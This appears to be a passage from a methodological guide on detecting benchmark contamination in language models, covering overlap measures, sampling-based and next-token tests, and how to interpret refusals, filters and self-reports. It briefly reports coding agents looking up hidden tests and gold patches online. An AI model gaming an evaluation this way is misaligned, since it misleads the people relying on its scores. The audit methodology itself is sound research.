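Yan and colleagues then read the agents' work on the 53 patches in the first three rows. Of these, 47 came from six bugs that, in their judgement, allow few natural fixes. If memory were the main cause, the close matches should be spread over more of the 60 bugs. If the models had memorised the fixes, they might also have done better on older bugs or on more popular repositories, but they did not. Yan and colleagues found no strong evidence of memorisation, but accept that comparing patches cannot rule it out.

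The expected overlap also depends on the kind of task. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines that appear in both patches divided by the number that appear in either. On refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, successful solutions had a mean similarity to the gold patch of 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that asked for new tests, the means for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were 0.08 to 0.11. Refactoring mostly moves existing code around, and 64% of the refactoring tasks specified the interface, so a lot of overlap is unavoidable.

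Raghavendra and colleagues describe the refactoring solutions as sharing roughly a third to half of the added lines, and conclude that the models wrote them independently. But Jaccard similarity can be mistaken for the share of lines that two patches have in common. Two ten-line patches with five lines in common have a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. For patches of equal length, a similarity of 0.51 means that about two-thirds of the lines are the same. A few complete copies among many original solutions may also have little effect on the mean, so the auditor should also check the highest scores.

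She can remove some of the innocent overlap by deleting lines that already appear in the issue or the existing code. The remaining lines should include the details that nobody needs to solve the task, such as the wording of a comment. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses a Claude model to compare each submitted patch with the gold patch and give a probability of memorisation between 0 and 1. Copied code and distinctive comments raise the probability, but overlap that any competent programmer would produce does not.

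If the agents had internet access, the auditor also has to check whether they looked up the solution. Cursor reports that one agent found a web page with both the hidden tests and the gold patch. Raghavendra and colleagues checked their logs for such lookups and found that two models had searched GitHub's file server in a total of 4 trials, all of which failed.

### Overlap in whole programs

The objection about obvious fixes is much weaker when the solution is thousands of lines long. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models written specifications for 186 programs and asked them to build each one from scratch, with no network access. Each specification describes what an existing public program does but leaves its internal design open. The median original program has about 7,400 lines of code.

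They measured overlap in sequences of 12 tokens:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

G₁₂ is the collection of all 12-token sequences in the model's code, including repeats, and R₁₂ is the same collection for the original program. The measure is strict. A 100-token file contains 89 such sequences, and changing one token in the middle breaks 12 of them, which lowers the containment of an otherwise perfect copy to 87%.

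For each model, the table shows the highest containment and the number of programs above each of two thresholds, both from a single run. The pass rate is the share of programs that passed every hidden test, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Pass rate | Highest containment | Programs above 50% | Programs above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
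| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Seven other models | 11.7–51.8% | 11.1–33.3% | 0 | 0 |

The most useful comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed nearly as many tasks as the two best Claude models from the same specifications but never exceeded 14.4% containment. A model can therefore meet the specifications without writing the original code, and memory is by far the most likely explanation for the programs above 75%. A score just over 50% deserves a closer look because the formula divides by the length of the model's own code, so a short program with a lot of standard boilerplate could score highly.

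The overlap does not mean that these models had seen the benchmark, because Ding and colleagues wrote the specifications and tests from scratch and only the original programs were on GitHub. GPT-5.6 Sol may well have trained on the same repositories without reproducing them, so its low score does not rule out exposure.

Copying also did not clearly help. Ding and colleagues found that the pass rate on programs above 50%, compared with the rest, was 0.6 percentage points lower for Claude Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 had 25 programs above 50%, so its 9.6-point difference amounts to two or three programs.

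## Measuring contamination from repeated samples and next-word predictions

A model can be familiar with a benchmark without reciting any of it. Token probabilities would show this familiarity, and an auditor with text-only access can estimate some of them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often a word comes next. If a model continues "A ferry carries 14 cars per" with "crossing" in 60 of 100 replies, the estimated probability of that word is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.05.

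Counting how often a model produces a given text in repeated samples is practical for a single word, but a long passage may almost never appear verbatim. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole passage is about 0.0014%, and an auditor would need about 70,000 samples to expect one exact copy. The methods in this section therefore accept near copies or partial overlap, or prompt the model for one word at a time.

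### CDD: how much do the answers vary?

CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) uses the variation among a model's answers to one question. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, reasoned that a model with a memorised answer will keep producing it, even when random sampling gives it the chance to write something else. Their procedure is:

1. Send the benchmark question at temperature 0 and record the reply, s₀.
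2. Send the same question 50 times at temperature 0.8 and record the replies s₁ to s₅₀.
3. Compute the edit distance, in tokens, between each sample and s₀.
4. Compute the peakedness, which is the share of samples that are close to s₀:

Peak = (1/n) Σ 1[ED(sᵢ, s₀) ≤ α · l]

5. Flag the question if Peak is greater than ξ.

Here n is the number of samples, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. ED is the edit distance, and l is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens. The default settings are α = 0.05 and ξ = 0.01. A sample may differ from a 100-token reply by up to five edits and still count. If all samples are shorter than 20 tokens, only an exact match counts.

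A threshold of 0.01 is easy to exceed, because one close sample in 50 gives a peakedness of 0.02 and triggers a flag. If a model has never seen a question but each sample has a 2% chance of landing close to s₀, the chance of at least one close sample in 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

CDD compares the samples with the model's own greedy reply rather than the benchmark's reference answer. This lets it detect training on a variant of an item that has a different solution from the original, which a comparison with the reference answer would miss. But a high score shows only that the model answers consistently, so the auditor still has to find out why.

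Dong and colleagues tested CDD on 2,224 cases. They fine-tuned four open models of about 7 billion parameters on HumanEval (164 Python problems) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems) for up to 20 passes. CDD's AUC was 0.76 on the code and 0.85 on the mathematics, compared with 0.49 and 0.70 for perplexity. At the default settings, it classified about 71% of the cases correctly. It also worked when the training data contained only reworded problems with different solutions, while the other methods did much worse.

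### What CDD misses

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) reports much worse results with smaller models. Sela fine-tuned Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters on data containing 1, 5 or 10 copies of each leaked item, then asked CDD to distinguish the leaked items from an equal number of clean ones. Some runs updated every weight, while others used LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank.

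The table shows detection accuracy on GSM8K for the largest model after three passes through the data. The first figure is for CDD and the second is for perplexity. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Weights trained | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 (0.19% as many weights as the model) | 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.78 |
| LoRA, rank 256 (5.9%) | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
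| All weights | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 |

With one copy of each item, CDD did no better than guessing, even though the model had trained on that copy three times. It reached an accuracy of 0.92 with ten copies and the larger LoRA setting. With the smaller setting, it took 20 passes through the ten copies to reach 0.92. On HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition problems, CDD's accuracy with one copy was between 0.50 and 0.53. These figures overstate CDD's accuracy, because Sela chose the threshold that gave the best results on the test items.

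In one of the leaked problems, a girl loses half of her 18 crayons and buys 20 more, and the task is to find how many she has. The low-capacity model had trained on ten copies of the solution, yet it answered 42 in its greedy reply and 38 in a sample. The fully fine-tuned model wrote the reference solution, ending in 29, both times. CDD missed the low-capacity model's exposure, but that exposure had not inflated the model's score on this problem.

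Sela warns against applying these results to larger models, which memorise more easily. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a single exposure raised the share of identical sample pairs from a 7-billion-parameter model more than twentyfold, from 0.35%. But both studies added the leaked items during fine-tuning, where they made up a noticeable part of a small dataset. A benchmark file that appears once among trillions of tokens of pre-training data would probably leave a weaker trace, so a negative CDD result is poor evidence that a commercial model is uncontaminated.

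### Why short or easy answers look contaminated

CDD can also produce false positives. Dong and colleagues argue that if a model's tokens have an average probability of 0.95, two samples will share the same 100 tokens only about 0.5% of the time, so repeated outputs most likely come from memory. This argument depends on reply length and the number of samples. The table assumes that every token of the greedy reply has a probability of 0.95.

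| Length of reply | Chance that one sample matches exactly | Chance of at least one match in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 77% | Almost 100% |
| 20 tokens | 36% | Almost 100% |
| 50 tokens | 7.7% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 26% |

Even at 100 tokens, CDD would flag about a quarter of such questions. The true share would be higher because the table omits near matches and the effect of sampling at temperature 0.8, which makes likely tokens more likely.

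If an auditor asks only for the number of ferry crossings, any competent model will answer "8" all 50 times, which gives a peakedness of 1. She should ask for worked solutions instead and use controls with answers of similar length. The controls should also be about as easy for the model, since a model that can solve a problem tends to solve it the same way each time.

CDD's best-known finding is about ChatGPT and HumanEval, and its main weakness concerns the difficulty of the problems. Dong and colleagues used much stricter settings for this finding, counting only exact matches (α = 0) and requiring more than 10 in 50 samples (ξ = 0.2). They also tested ChatGPT on a rewritten HumanEval and on 90 problems that a programming contest site had published after ChatGPT's training cutoff. The rewritten HumanEval had new function signatures and task descriptions translated into other languages.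 The figures are for two 2023 versions of ChatGPT.

| Problems | Solved, older / newer version | Flagged, older / newer version |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 61% / 72% | 24% / 41% |
| HumanEval, rewritten | 43% / 47% | 10% / 11% |
| Contest problems after the cutoff | 6% / 8% | 0% / 0% |

Dong and colleagues call this strong evidence of contamination. ChatGPT may well have trained on HumanEval, but the share of flagged problems rises with the share it could solve. The contest problems were so hard for the model that its answers would have varied in any case. A better control would be new Python problems that the model solves about 70% of the time.

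CDD must be adapted somewhat for current models, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra do not let users set the temperatures it needs. An auditor could drop the greedy reply and compare every pair of samples instead, as Dong and colleagues do when they first define the distribution of edit distances. Their thresholds would no longer apply, so she would have to set new ones using her controls.

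### Comparing many samples with the true text

SaMIA (sampling-based membership inference attack) compares the samples with the benchmark itself. In *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks*, Kaneko, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave a model the first half of a text and sampled ten continuations at temperature 1. For each continuation, they computed ROUGE-1, the share of words in the true second half that also appear in the continuation, in any order. The average over the ten samples is a "pseudo-likelihood", a rough substitute for the probability of the true text.

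Suppose the true continuation of the ferry question is "How many crossings does it need for 100 cars?" and the model writes these two samples:

- "How many crossings are needed for 100 cars?" contains six of the nine true words, so it scores 0.67.
- "The crossing takes 20 minutes. How long would 100 cars need?" contains four of them, so it scores 0.44.

The second sample is a different question, but it gets a fairly high score because it shares a subject and some common words with the original. Average scores like this partly measure how predictable the vocabulary is.

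On WikiMIA, SaMIA's average AUC was between 0.60 and 0.66 for four open models. Multiplying each sample's score by its compressed size, which penalises repetitive output, raised the average to between 0.62 and 0.71. SaMIA worked better on long texts. For OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, the AUC rose from 0.55 for passages of 32 words to 0.80 for passages of 256 words, but the 0.80 comes from only 82 passages. Most benchmark questions are closer to the shorter length. All these results come from WikiMIA, whose two halves can be told apart by a word count.

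*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* describes a stricter measure of overlap. It counts a word of the true ending only if the word belongs to a run of at least L words that also appears in the sample:

Coverage = (words of the true ending inside a shared run of at least L words) / (all words of the true ending)

With L set to 3, the first ferry sample still scores 0.67, because it contains the runs "How many crossings" and "for 100 cars". The second drops to 0. The method draws 50 or 100 samples and usually keeps the highest score instead of the average, because a model may reproduce a memorized passage only occasionally. The paper justifies this by assuming that a model will rarely reproduce an unseen ending by accident. That assumption fails for short benchmark questions with predictable endings, because drawing 100 samples gives the model 100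 chances to guess the ending.

The method's results on GPT-4 depend heavily on the choice of controls. Its AUC was 0.84 on WikiMIA-24, where the seen and unseen passages come from different articles and periods. The same paper introduced a harder test that compares Wikipedia summaries from 2016 with later versions of the same summaries. On this test, the AUC fell to 0.57 for GPT-4, and from 0.83 to 0.55 for GPT-4o. Much of the original performance therefore probably came from differences in subject and date. However, the harder test may understate the method's accuracy, since a model that has memorized the old version of a summary will also reproduce any wording the new version kept.

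*Leak It* (2026), which builds on SaMIA, reports that aggregate scores do not beat a blind baseline, though a few texts can still be extracted. Averages over many samples may therefore add little for an auditor who already has a few long, exact completions.

### Asking for one word at a time

A sampled continuation soon drifts from the true text. If the model writes "are needed" where the ferry question has "does it need", the rest of the continuation builds on the model's own wording. SimMIA avoids this by giving the model the true text up to each word and asking only for the next one.

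Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, score each guess by its similarity in meaning to the true word, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). If the true word is "cars", a guess of "vehicles" earns partial credit. The average over the samples is s(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎), where xᵢ is the true word and x₍<ᵢ₎ is the text before it. They repeat the test with a set of unseen passages, P, placed in front of the text, and combine the two results:

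SimMIA(x) = −(1/L) Σ s(xᵢ | P, x₍<ᵢ₎) / s(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

L is the number of words. The added passages should disrupt recall of a memorised text, which lowers the ratio and raises the final score. CoDeC uses the same idea, but with log-probabilities instead of sampled words.

To test commercial models, Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25, which treats Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 as seen and events from March to September 2025 as unseen. SimMIA's AUC was 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.76 for GPT-5-Chat and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well above SaMIA's 0.57 to 0.66. But the two groups of events are more than eight years apart, so differences in date may explain much of these scores.

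An experiment in Yi and Li's appendix makes it more likely that their method partly measures whether a text resembles the added passages. In the main tests, the added passages came from the same pool as the unseen texts, so they also described recent events. This would help a model predict the unseen texts whether or not it had memorised the older ones. When Yi and Li took the added passages from elsewhere, the AUC on Pythia fell from 0.70–0.75 to 0.50–0.60. Even with other Wikipedia passages, it was no better than chance. Without any added passages, it was 0.54–0.57.

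SimMIA is also expensive. A 32-word passage has 31 positions to predict, so taking ten samples per position with the added passages and ten without them requires 620 one-word replies. Yi and Li normally used 100 samples, but cut this to ten on WikiMIA-25 to save money. A benchmark of 500 questions with 45 words each would require 440,000 replies at ten samples.

### Counting the predictions that context helps or hurts

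Lau and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer predictions, requesting only one at each of a few selected positions. It also compares predictions with and without other text in front, but takes that text from the benchmark itself. As with CoDeC, the added text should improve predictions on an unseen benchmark and can disrupt the recall of a memorised one.

1. Take 100 documents from the dataset. In a benchmark, each item is a document.
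2. For each document, find the three others that share the most vocabulary with it, and take 100 tokens from each as context.
3. Choose up to 16 positions where the true token, together with at least one token before it, also occurs in the context. Skip the first ten tokens, and give priority to the longest matches.
4. At each position, give the model the true text up to that point at temperature 0 and check whether it predicts the next token correctly.
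5. Repeat step 4 with the context in front.
6. Compare the two predictions:

δⱼ = 1[correct with context] − 1[correct without context]

A value of +1 means that the context helped, −1 means that it hurt, and 0 means that it made no difference to whether the prediction was correct. The contamination score is the share of the changed predictions that the context hurt:

S = n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of predictions that the context helped and hurt. For example, Lau and colleagues show a patent text from Pythia's training data for which the context helped 2 predictions and hurt 11, so S is 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, it helped 10 and hurt 1, so S is 0.09.

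The method targets a few positions because most are uninformative. Adding the context changes only about 10% of predictions, so an auditor picking positions at random would need about 160 to find 16 that change. The matching rule in step 3 is far from perfect at finding these positions, but it reached the same accuracy as random selection with only about a third as many requests.

Testing 16 positions in each of 100 documents under two conditions takes 3,200 requests. Testing every position would take 40,000 if each document had 200 tokens. Lau and colleagues spent at most $133 auditing five commercial models with 12 datasets each.

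### Results on open models

On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.952. To estimate error rates, Lau and colleagues set the threshold for each model using only the unseen datasets of the other models. The method then flagged 116 of 129 seen datasets and 9 of 179 unseen ones. Six of the nine false alarms involved the same collection of 2025 patents, so a collection with unusual wording may cause false alarms on multiple models.

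These unseen datasets were mostly newer than the models, so a method could appear to detect contamination when it was only detecting the age of the text. A classifier given only the text could separate the seen and unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.718. Lau and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, fine-tuning 14 models on randomly chosen datasets so that neither date nor subject determined which ones the models were trained on. The table gives the AUC for whole datasets, then for single documents.

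| Method | Pre-trained models, mostly date-based controls | Models fine-tuned on random datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | 0.952 / 0.780 | 0.858 / 0.706 |
| SaMIA | 0.562 / 0.547 | 0.835 / 0.738 |
| SimMIA | 0.674 / 0.558 | 0.607 / 0.531 |
| Greedy completion of 50 tokens | 0.732 / 0.542 | 0.757 / 0.571 |

Random assignment makes the second column a fairer test of whether a method detects exposure, but fine-tuning on a few datasets also leaves a stronger trace than pre-training, which may be why SaMIA did so much better there. In the same experiment, a simpler test that counts correct next-token predictions without any context reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 with the same number of requests. It reached at most 0.79 on the pre-trained models, so the comparison with context seems most useful when the trace is weak.

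A smaller experiment gives the clearest evidence that the score responds to training. Lau and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Pythia-410M on GSM8K, on MBPP (a set of Python problems), on both or on neither. A text classifier can tell the two datasets apart perfectly, so a method that only picked up differences in wording would separate them in all four cases. The score's AUC for separating them was close to 0.5 when the model had seen both or neither. When it had seen only one, the AUC was about 0.95, and the dataset it had seen scored higher.

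The results for single documents are too weak to support a claim about one benchmark item. On the pre-trained models, the method detected only 17% of seen documents at a 5% false-positive rate.

### Results on commercial models

The method did not separate datasets reliably on any of the five commercial models. The table shows the scores for three of them, with 95% intervals. The last two rows are controls from 2026.

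| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-k2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.25 (0.16–0.34) | 0.34 (0.27–0.42) | 0.21 (0.16–0.28) |
| GSM8K | 0.27 (0.22–0.32) | 0.49 (0.43–0.56) | 0.16 (0.11–0.20) |
| MATH-500 | 0.40 (0.29–0.50) | 0.52 (0.46–0.59) | 0.42 (0.34–0.51) |
| Wikipedia | 0.42 (0.35–0.50) | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) |
| AIME 2026 | 0.52 (0.36–0.67) | 0.50 (0.37–0.61) | 0.30 (0.18–0.41) |
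| Reddit 2026 | 0.48 (0.40–0.56) | 0.48 (0.39–0.58) | 0.46 (0.39–0.53) |

Wikipedia was almost certainly in the training data of all three models, yet its scores are close to those of the 2026 Reddit posts. The two controls also differ on Kimi, at 0.30 and 0.46, so an auditor would find Wikipedia suspicious if AIME were the only control, but not if Reddit were.

The Claude scores are even less informative, because the models mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00 on MATH-500, the highest possible value, but this came from three changed predictions in one document. It scored 0.95 on a set of biomedical papers, but in every case where the context made a prediction worse, the model had reformatted the text or replied as an assistant. An auditor should read the replies behind a high score and report the number of changed predictions next to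 it.

### Why stronger models weaken the signal

The score depends on the predictions that context changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A strong model predicts common prose and standard benchmark formats correctly with or without the context, so fewer predictions change. If 10% of predictions change across 1,600 positions, that leaves 160 changed predictions, and a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.08. If only 1% change, that leaves 16, and the margin is about 0.25.

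Lau and colleagues attribute the weak results on familiar text, including MMLU, to a shortage of changed predictions. This is probably only part of the explanation. A shortage would make the MMLU scores noisy, but Kimi's interval for MMLU is narrower than its interval for Reddit and lies entirely below it. Something else seems to lower the score. One possibility is that MMLU questions share a fixed layout, so other questions help the model predict the layout even if it has memorised the content.

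Greater ability also distorts the other methods in this section, but in the opposite direction. A stronger model solves more problems in a consistent way, which raises its CDD scores. It also predicts unseen text better, which raises its overlap with true endings. Thresholds set on older or smaller models would therefore produce more false alarms when applied to stronger ones.

### Running next-word tests through a chat interface

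The method of Lau and colleagues also needs prefill, which Claude Fable 5.2 does not accept. In a check on open models, the models ranked the correct token first at 74% of positions with plain text and 73% with prefill, but at under 2% when given the same text as a user message. Temperature matters much less. Raising it from 0 to 1 on six open models lowered the average AUC only from 0.81 to 0.77.

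Telling a model to return only the next token may partly replace prefill. Yi and Li did this with chat models and got enough usable guesses to compute their scores. Nobody has tested this instruction with the context comparison.

A pilot run can show whether a full audit is worth paying for. The auditor could request the next word at a few hundred positions in old, widely copied text, such as well-known Wikipedia articles. If the model is right only about 1% of the time, as the two Claude models were, the problem lies in the interface, and a full audit would mostly measure that problem rather than contamination.

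## Reading refusals, filtered replies and off-task answers

Many replies from a commercial model contain no attempt to reproduce the benchmark text. If the auditor records them all as "no match", she can't distinguish between four different events. The table shows how each might look after she sends the first 40% of the longer ferry question and asks for the rest.

| Event | Possible reply | If the model has seen the text | If it has not |
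|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to quote | "I can't reproduce items from a published dataset." | It might have been able to write the passage | It may decline any request to copy a named source |
| Says it does not know the text | "I don't recognise this question." | The denial is wrong | The denial is right |
| Answers as an assistant | "What would you like to work out about the ferry?" | It misread the task | It misread the task |
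| Stopped by a provider's filter | A few words, then nothing | The filter may have found a copy in stored text | The filter may have reacted to something else |

An assistant-style answer is the least informative of these, and such answers spoiled Lau and colleagues' audit of two Claude models. The audit also had technical failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 112 empty replies on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 returned none.

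### Why a refusal is usually missing data

A refusal hides the result that the auditor wanted, namely what the model would have written. Suppose she tests 100 items, the model refuses 40, and 6 of the other 60 replies match the benchmark. She could report any of three match rates:

- 6/60 = 10%, if she leaves the refusals out.
- 6/100 = 6%, if none of the refused items would have matched.
- (6 + 40)/100 = 46%, if all of them would have matched.

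The 10% is a fair estimate for the whole benchmark only if the refused items resemble the answered ones, and they may well not. A model might refuse more often when a passage looks like published text, and it may have memorized those passages best. Without further evidence, she can say only that between 6% and 46% of the 100 items would match. This range accounts for the refusals but not for the sampling error from choosing 100 items from a larger benchmark. Including that error, with 95% confidence limits at each end, widens the range to about 2% to 56%.

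Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, asked ChatGPT to generate the first items of a named dataset. They called the model contaminated if it produced real items with their labels, "suspicious" if it produced only features such as the format or ID numbers, and clean if it produced neither. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried this method on GPT-4, the result was "suspicious" for all 14 dataset splits, probably because safety filters stopped the model from copying the data.

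Human reviewers had judged seven of those splits contaminated and seven clean, using the completion test. Counting every "suspicious" split as contaminated would therefore have been right half the time, and so would counting every one as clean. (Golchin and Surdeanu give 9 out of 14 for the most favourable reading, but their own list of contaminated splits implies 7.)

A refusal can contain evidence of contamination. If the auditor asks only for "item 41 of Arithmetic set B" and the model declines to quote "the ferry question", it has revealed a detail that was not in the prompt.

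### When the refusal rate is informative

Refusals can also be informative as a group. Suppose the model refuses 40 of 100 benchmark items but only 10 of 100 matched controls. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so something about the benchmark items makes refusals more likely.

A gap in refusal rates between the benchmark items and the controls may have causes other than memory. The prompt may name a well-known dataset, or the items may quote news articles or touch on a sensitive subject such as toxic chemicals. The auditor can check the first explanation by sending the controls under the benchmark's name and the benchmark items without it. If the gap disappears, the name caused it. If the gap remains, and the controls match the items in subject and style, the model may be recognising the text. This is still weak evidence of contamination, because no study cited here has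 measured how often exposure changes a model's refusal rate.

### Filters that check stored text

A provider's filter can be more informative than a refusal if the filter reacts only to text in a stored collection. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) analysed filters that compare a model's output with its training data and block copies. An exact filter blocks every run of k tokens that occurs in the data it checks, so any run of k tokens that appears in a reply is absent from that data.

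A missing passage is harder to interpret, because the filter may have blocked it or the model may have been unlikely to write it. Debenedetti and colleagues could distinguish these explanations on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, because it let users turn the filter on or off. If Copilot wrote a passage with the filter off but not with it on, the filter had probably blocked it.

They applied this comparison to code added to one popular repository over several years. With the filter on, Copilot could write all the sampled code from after October 2021, so they concluded that its training data ended around then. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cutoff. The result is less certain for any single piece of code, because Copilot's filter probably used approximate matching and could block text that only resembled its stored data.

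The inference also depends on what the filter stores. A provider could check replies against something other than the training data, such as a web index or a list of protected works. If the model's replies vary between requests, a single changed reply may not be due to the filter.

Such filters complicate the audit's earlier completion test. An exact filter is most likely to remove the passages the model remembers best, so a model that had memorised the whole benchmark might return no exact matches. If an exact match gets through, the filter's collection probably lacks that passage, although the model may have learned it from a near copy or from data the filter does not cover.

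### What Gemini's recitation flag does not show

Google's RECITATION stop reason looks like a filter of this kind. Google's Gemini API reference defines it as a reply "flagged for recitation reasons". Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* mentions potential copyright violations, and another Google Cloud page refers to "unauthorized citations". None of these pages specifies which texts the filter compares a reply with.

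Developers have reported flags that have no obvious connection with training data:

- In *finishReason: RECITATION on users' OWN legal documents*, the developer of a legal assistant describes frequent flags when Gemini 3 Flash analyses contracts and police reports that users have uploaded.
- In *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer gets the flag while transcribing documents that the company has the rights to use.
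- In *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a user gets it after asking for a PHP function that works with a database.

These are complaints on support forums, and some of the flagged replies may have contained standard clauses or common code that also appear online. But in the first two cases the text was already in the prompt, so the model could copy it without having memorized it. The same could happen in an audit, where the prompt contains part of a benchmark question.

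A RECITATION flag therefore does not prove that the model trained on the benchmark, or even that it could write the passage from memory. The absence of a flag proves nothing either, since the model may have written something else. The auditor can learn more from how often flags occur. If the filter stops 12 of 100 benchmark replies and none of 100 replies to unpublished controls with equally long prompts, its collection probably contains the benchmark or something close to it. This difference does not show whether the training data contains it too.

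Other stop reasons are even less relevant to contamination. SAFETY means the reply may contain a safety violation, which a chemistry benchmark could easily trigger. Google Cloud notes that a blocked reply arrives empty when the user is streaming (receiving the text as the model writes it). An auditor who saves only the text could mistake the empty reply for a technical failure.

### Asking the model whether it has seen the benchmark

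A model's own answer about when its training data ends may be wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns that models may give a cutoff that is too early while also making up events from long after their training ended. Some published studies have nevertheless relied on such answers. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* reports that ChatGPT gave January 2022 as the end of its training data, and infers that it had no direct prior knowledge of the exam.

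The best measurement of such self-reports comes from finance. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,226 dated facts, such as monthly inflation figures and share prices. They asked models to choose the correct value from a short list. In a separate prompt, they listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess.

GPT-5 chose correctly for 76% of the 1,340 facts that simple strategies could not guess, compared with about 27% expected by chance. But it claimed to know only 38% of the full set, and it got 61% right among the facts it said it did not know. Llama-3.3-70B instead overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts up to early 2023.

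The wording of the question also mattered. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed. These questions were about facts, and nobody knows whether the same error rates apply to questions about benchmarks. Still, a model's statements about where it learned something are weak evidence when its statements about what it knows are so often wrong.

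In *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (2023), researchers tested ChatGPT on 25 language tasks, asked it whether it had been trained on each dataset, and recorded its answers. They also made their own estimates of how likely this was.

| Researchers' estimate | Tasks | ChatGPT said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | 13 | 10 |
| Probable | 10 | 0 |
| Rather not | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 1 | 0 |

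The answers roughly match the estimates, but the estimates are not ground truth because the researchers based them on whether a dataset was publicly available. ChatGPT may also have answered yes for the datasets discussed most in its training data. It answered yes for a collection of aggressive Wikipedia comments and no for a version of it with individual annotators' ratings. The only certain negative control was an unpublished Polish dataset, for which ChatGPT correctly answered no. By the formula used earlier for clean controls, that one result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 95%.

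There is little reason to expect models to answer accurately about their training data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what models say about themselves is generic, and that nothing in training selects for an accurate picture of themselves. Training also doesn't give a model a list of the files its text came from.

A model can also know a lot about a benchmark without having seen its questions. Papers give a benchmark's name, size, format and typical scores, and often print an example or two. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, argue that models can learn about a person or organisation from scattered mentions, even if they cannot recite any one source. Their tests for this knowledge reached an AUC of up to 0.97 for people but did less well for organisations. A model could plausibly learn about MMLU in the same way, from papers alone.

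When Sainz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for items from ACE05, a dataset for extracting information from text, it produced the right format and plausible document IDs, but the example did not exist. They still took this as proof that the model had seen the dataset. ChatGPT could have learned the same things from documentation or code for loading the dataset, which undermines their "suspicious" label.

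If an auditor asks the question anyway, she should also ask about invented benchmarks with realistic names, and treat the answers as background. The developer is much better placed to answer because it can search the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls for this kind of disclosure.

### A coding scheme for replies

The auditor should settle on the codes before she sees any results, and use the same ones for benchmark items and controls. This scheme suits a completion test:

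| Code | Reply | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Reproduces the missing text, by the rule fixed in advance | Match |
| Miss | Attempts the missing text but does not match | No match |
| Declined | Refuses to quote | Missing |
| Denied | Says it does not know the text, with no attempt | Missing |
| Off-task | Solves the question, comments on it or asks what to do | Missing |
| Filtered | The stop reason names a filter | Missing |
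| Failed | Empty, an error, or cut short by the length limit | Missing, after a fixed number of repeats |

A reply coded "denied" counts as missing data because GPT-5's denials in the finance study were so often wrong. A reply counts as a match if it contains the whole withheld passage before a filter or length limit stops it. A separate column should record any correct benchmark detail that was not in the prompt, whatever the reply's code. Whoever assigns the codes should not know which items are controls.

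Two studies of ordinary test performance handled replies without a usable answer differently. *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* left them out of its scores, which did little harm because they made up at most 2.4% of any task. *Trialling a Large Language Model (ChatGPT) in General Practice* retried a question up to three times if ChatGPT gave no definite answer, then recorded "null". In a contamination audit, it is safer to repeat only requests that failed for technical reasons and to leave refusals as they are. Repeating or rewording a request until the model complies would give the items refused most often extra chances to match, and these may be mostly benchmark items.

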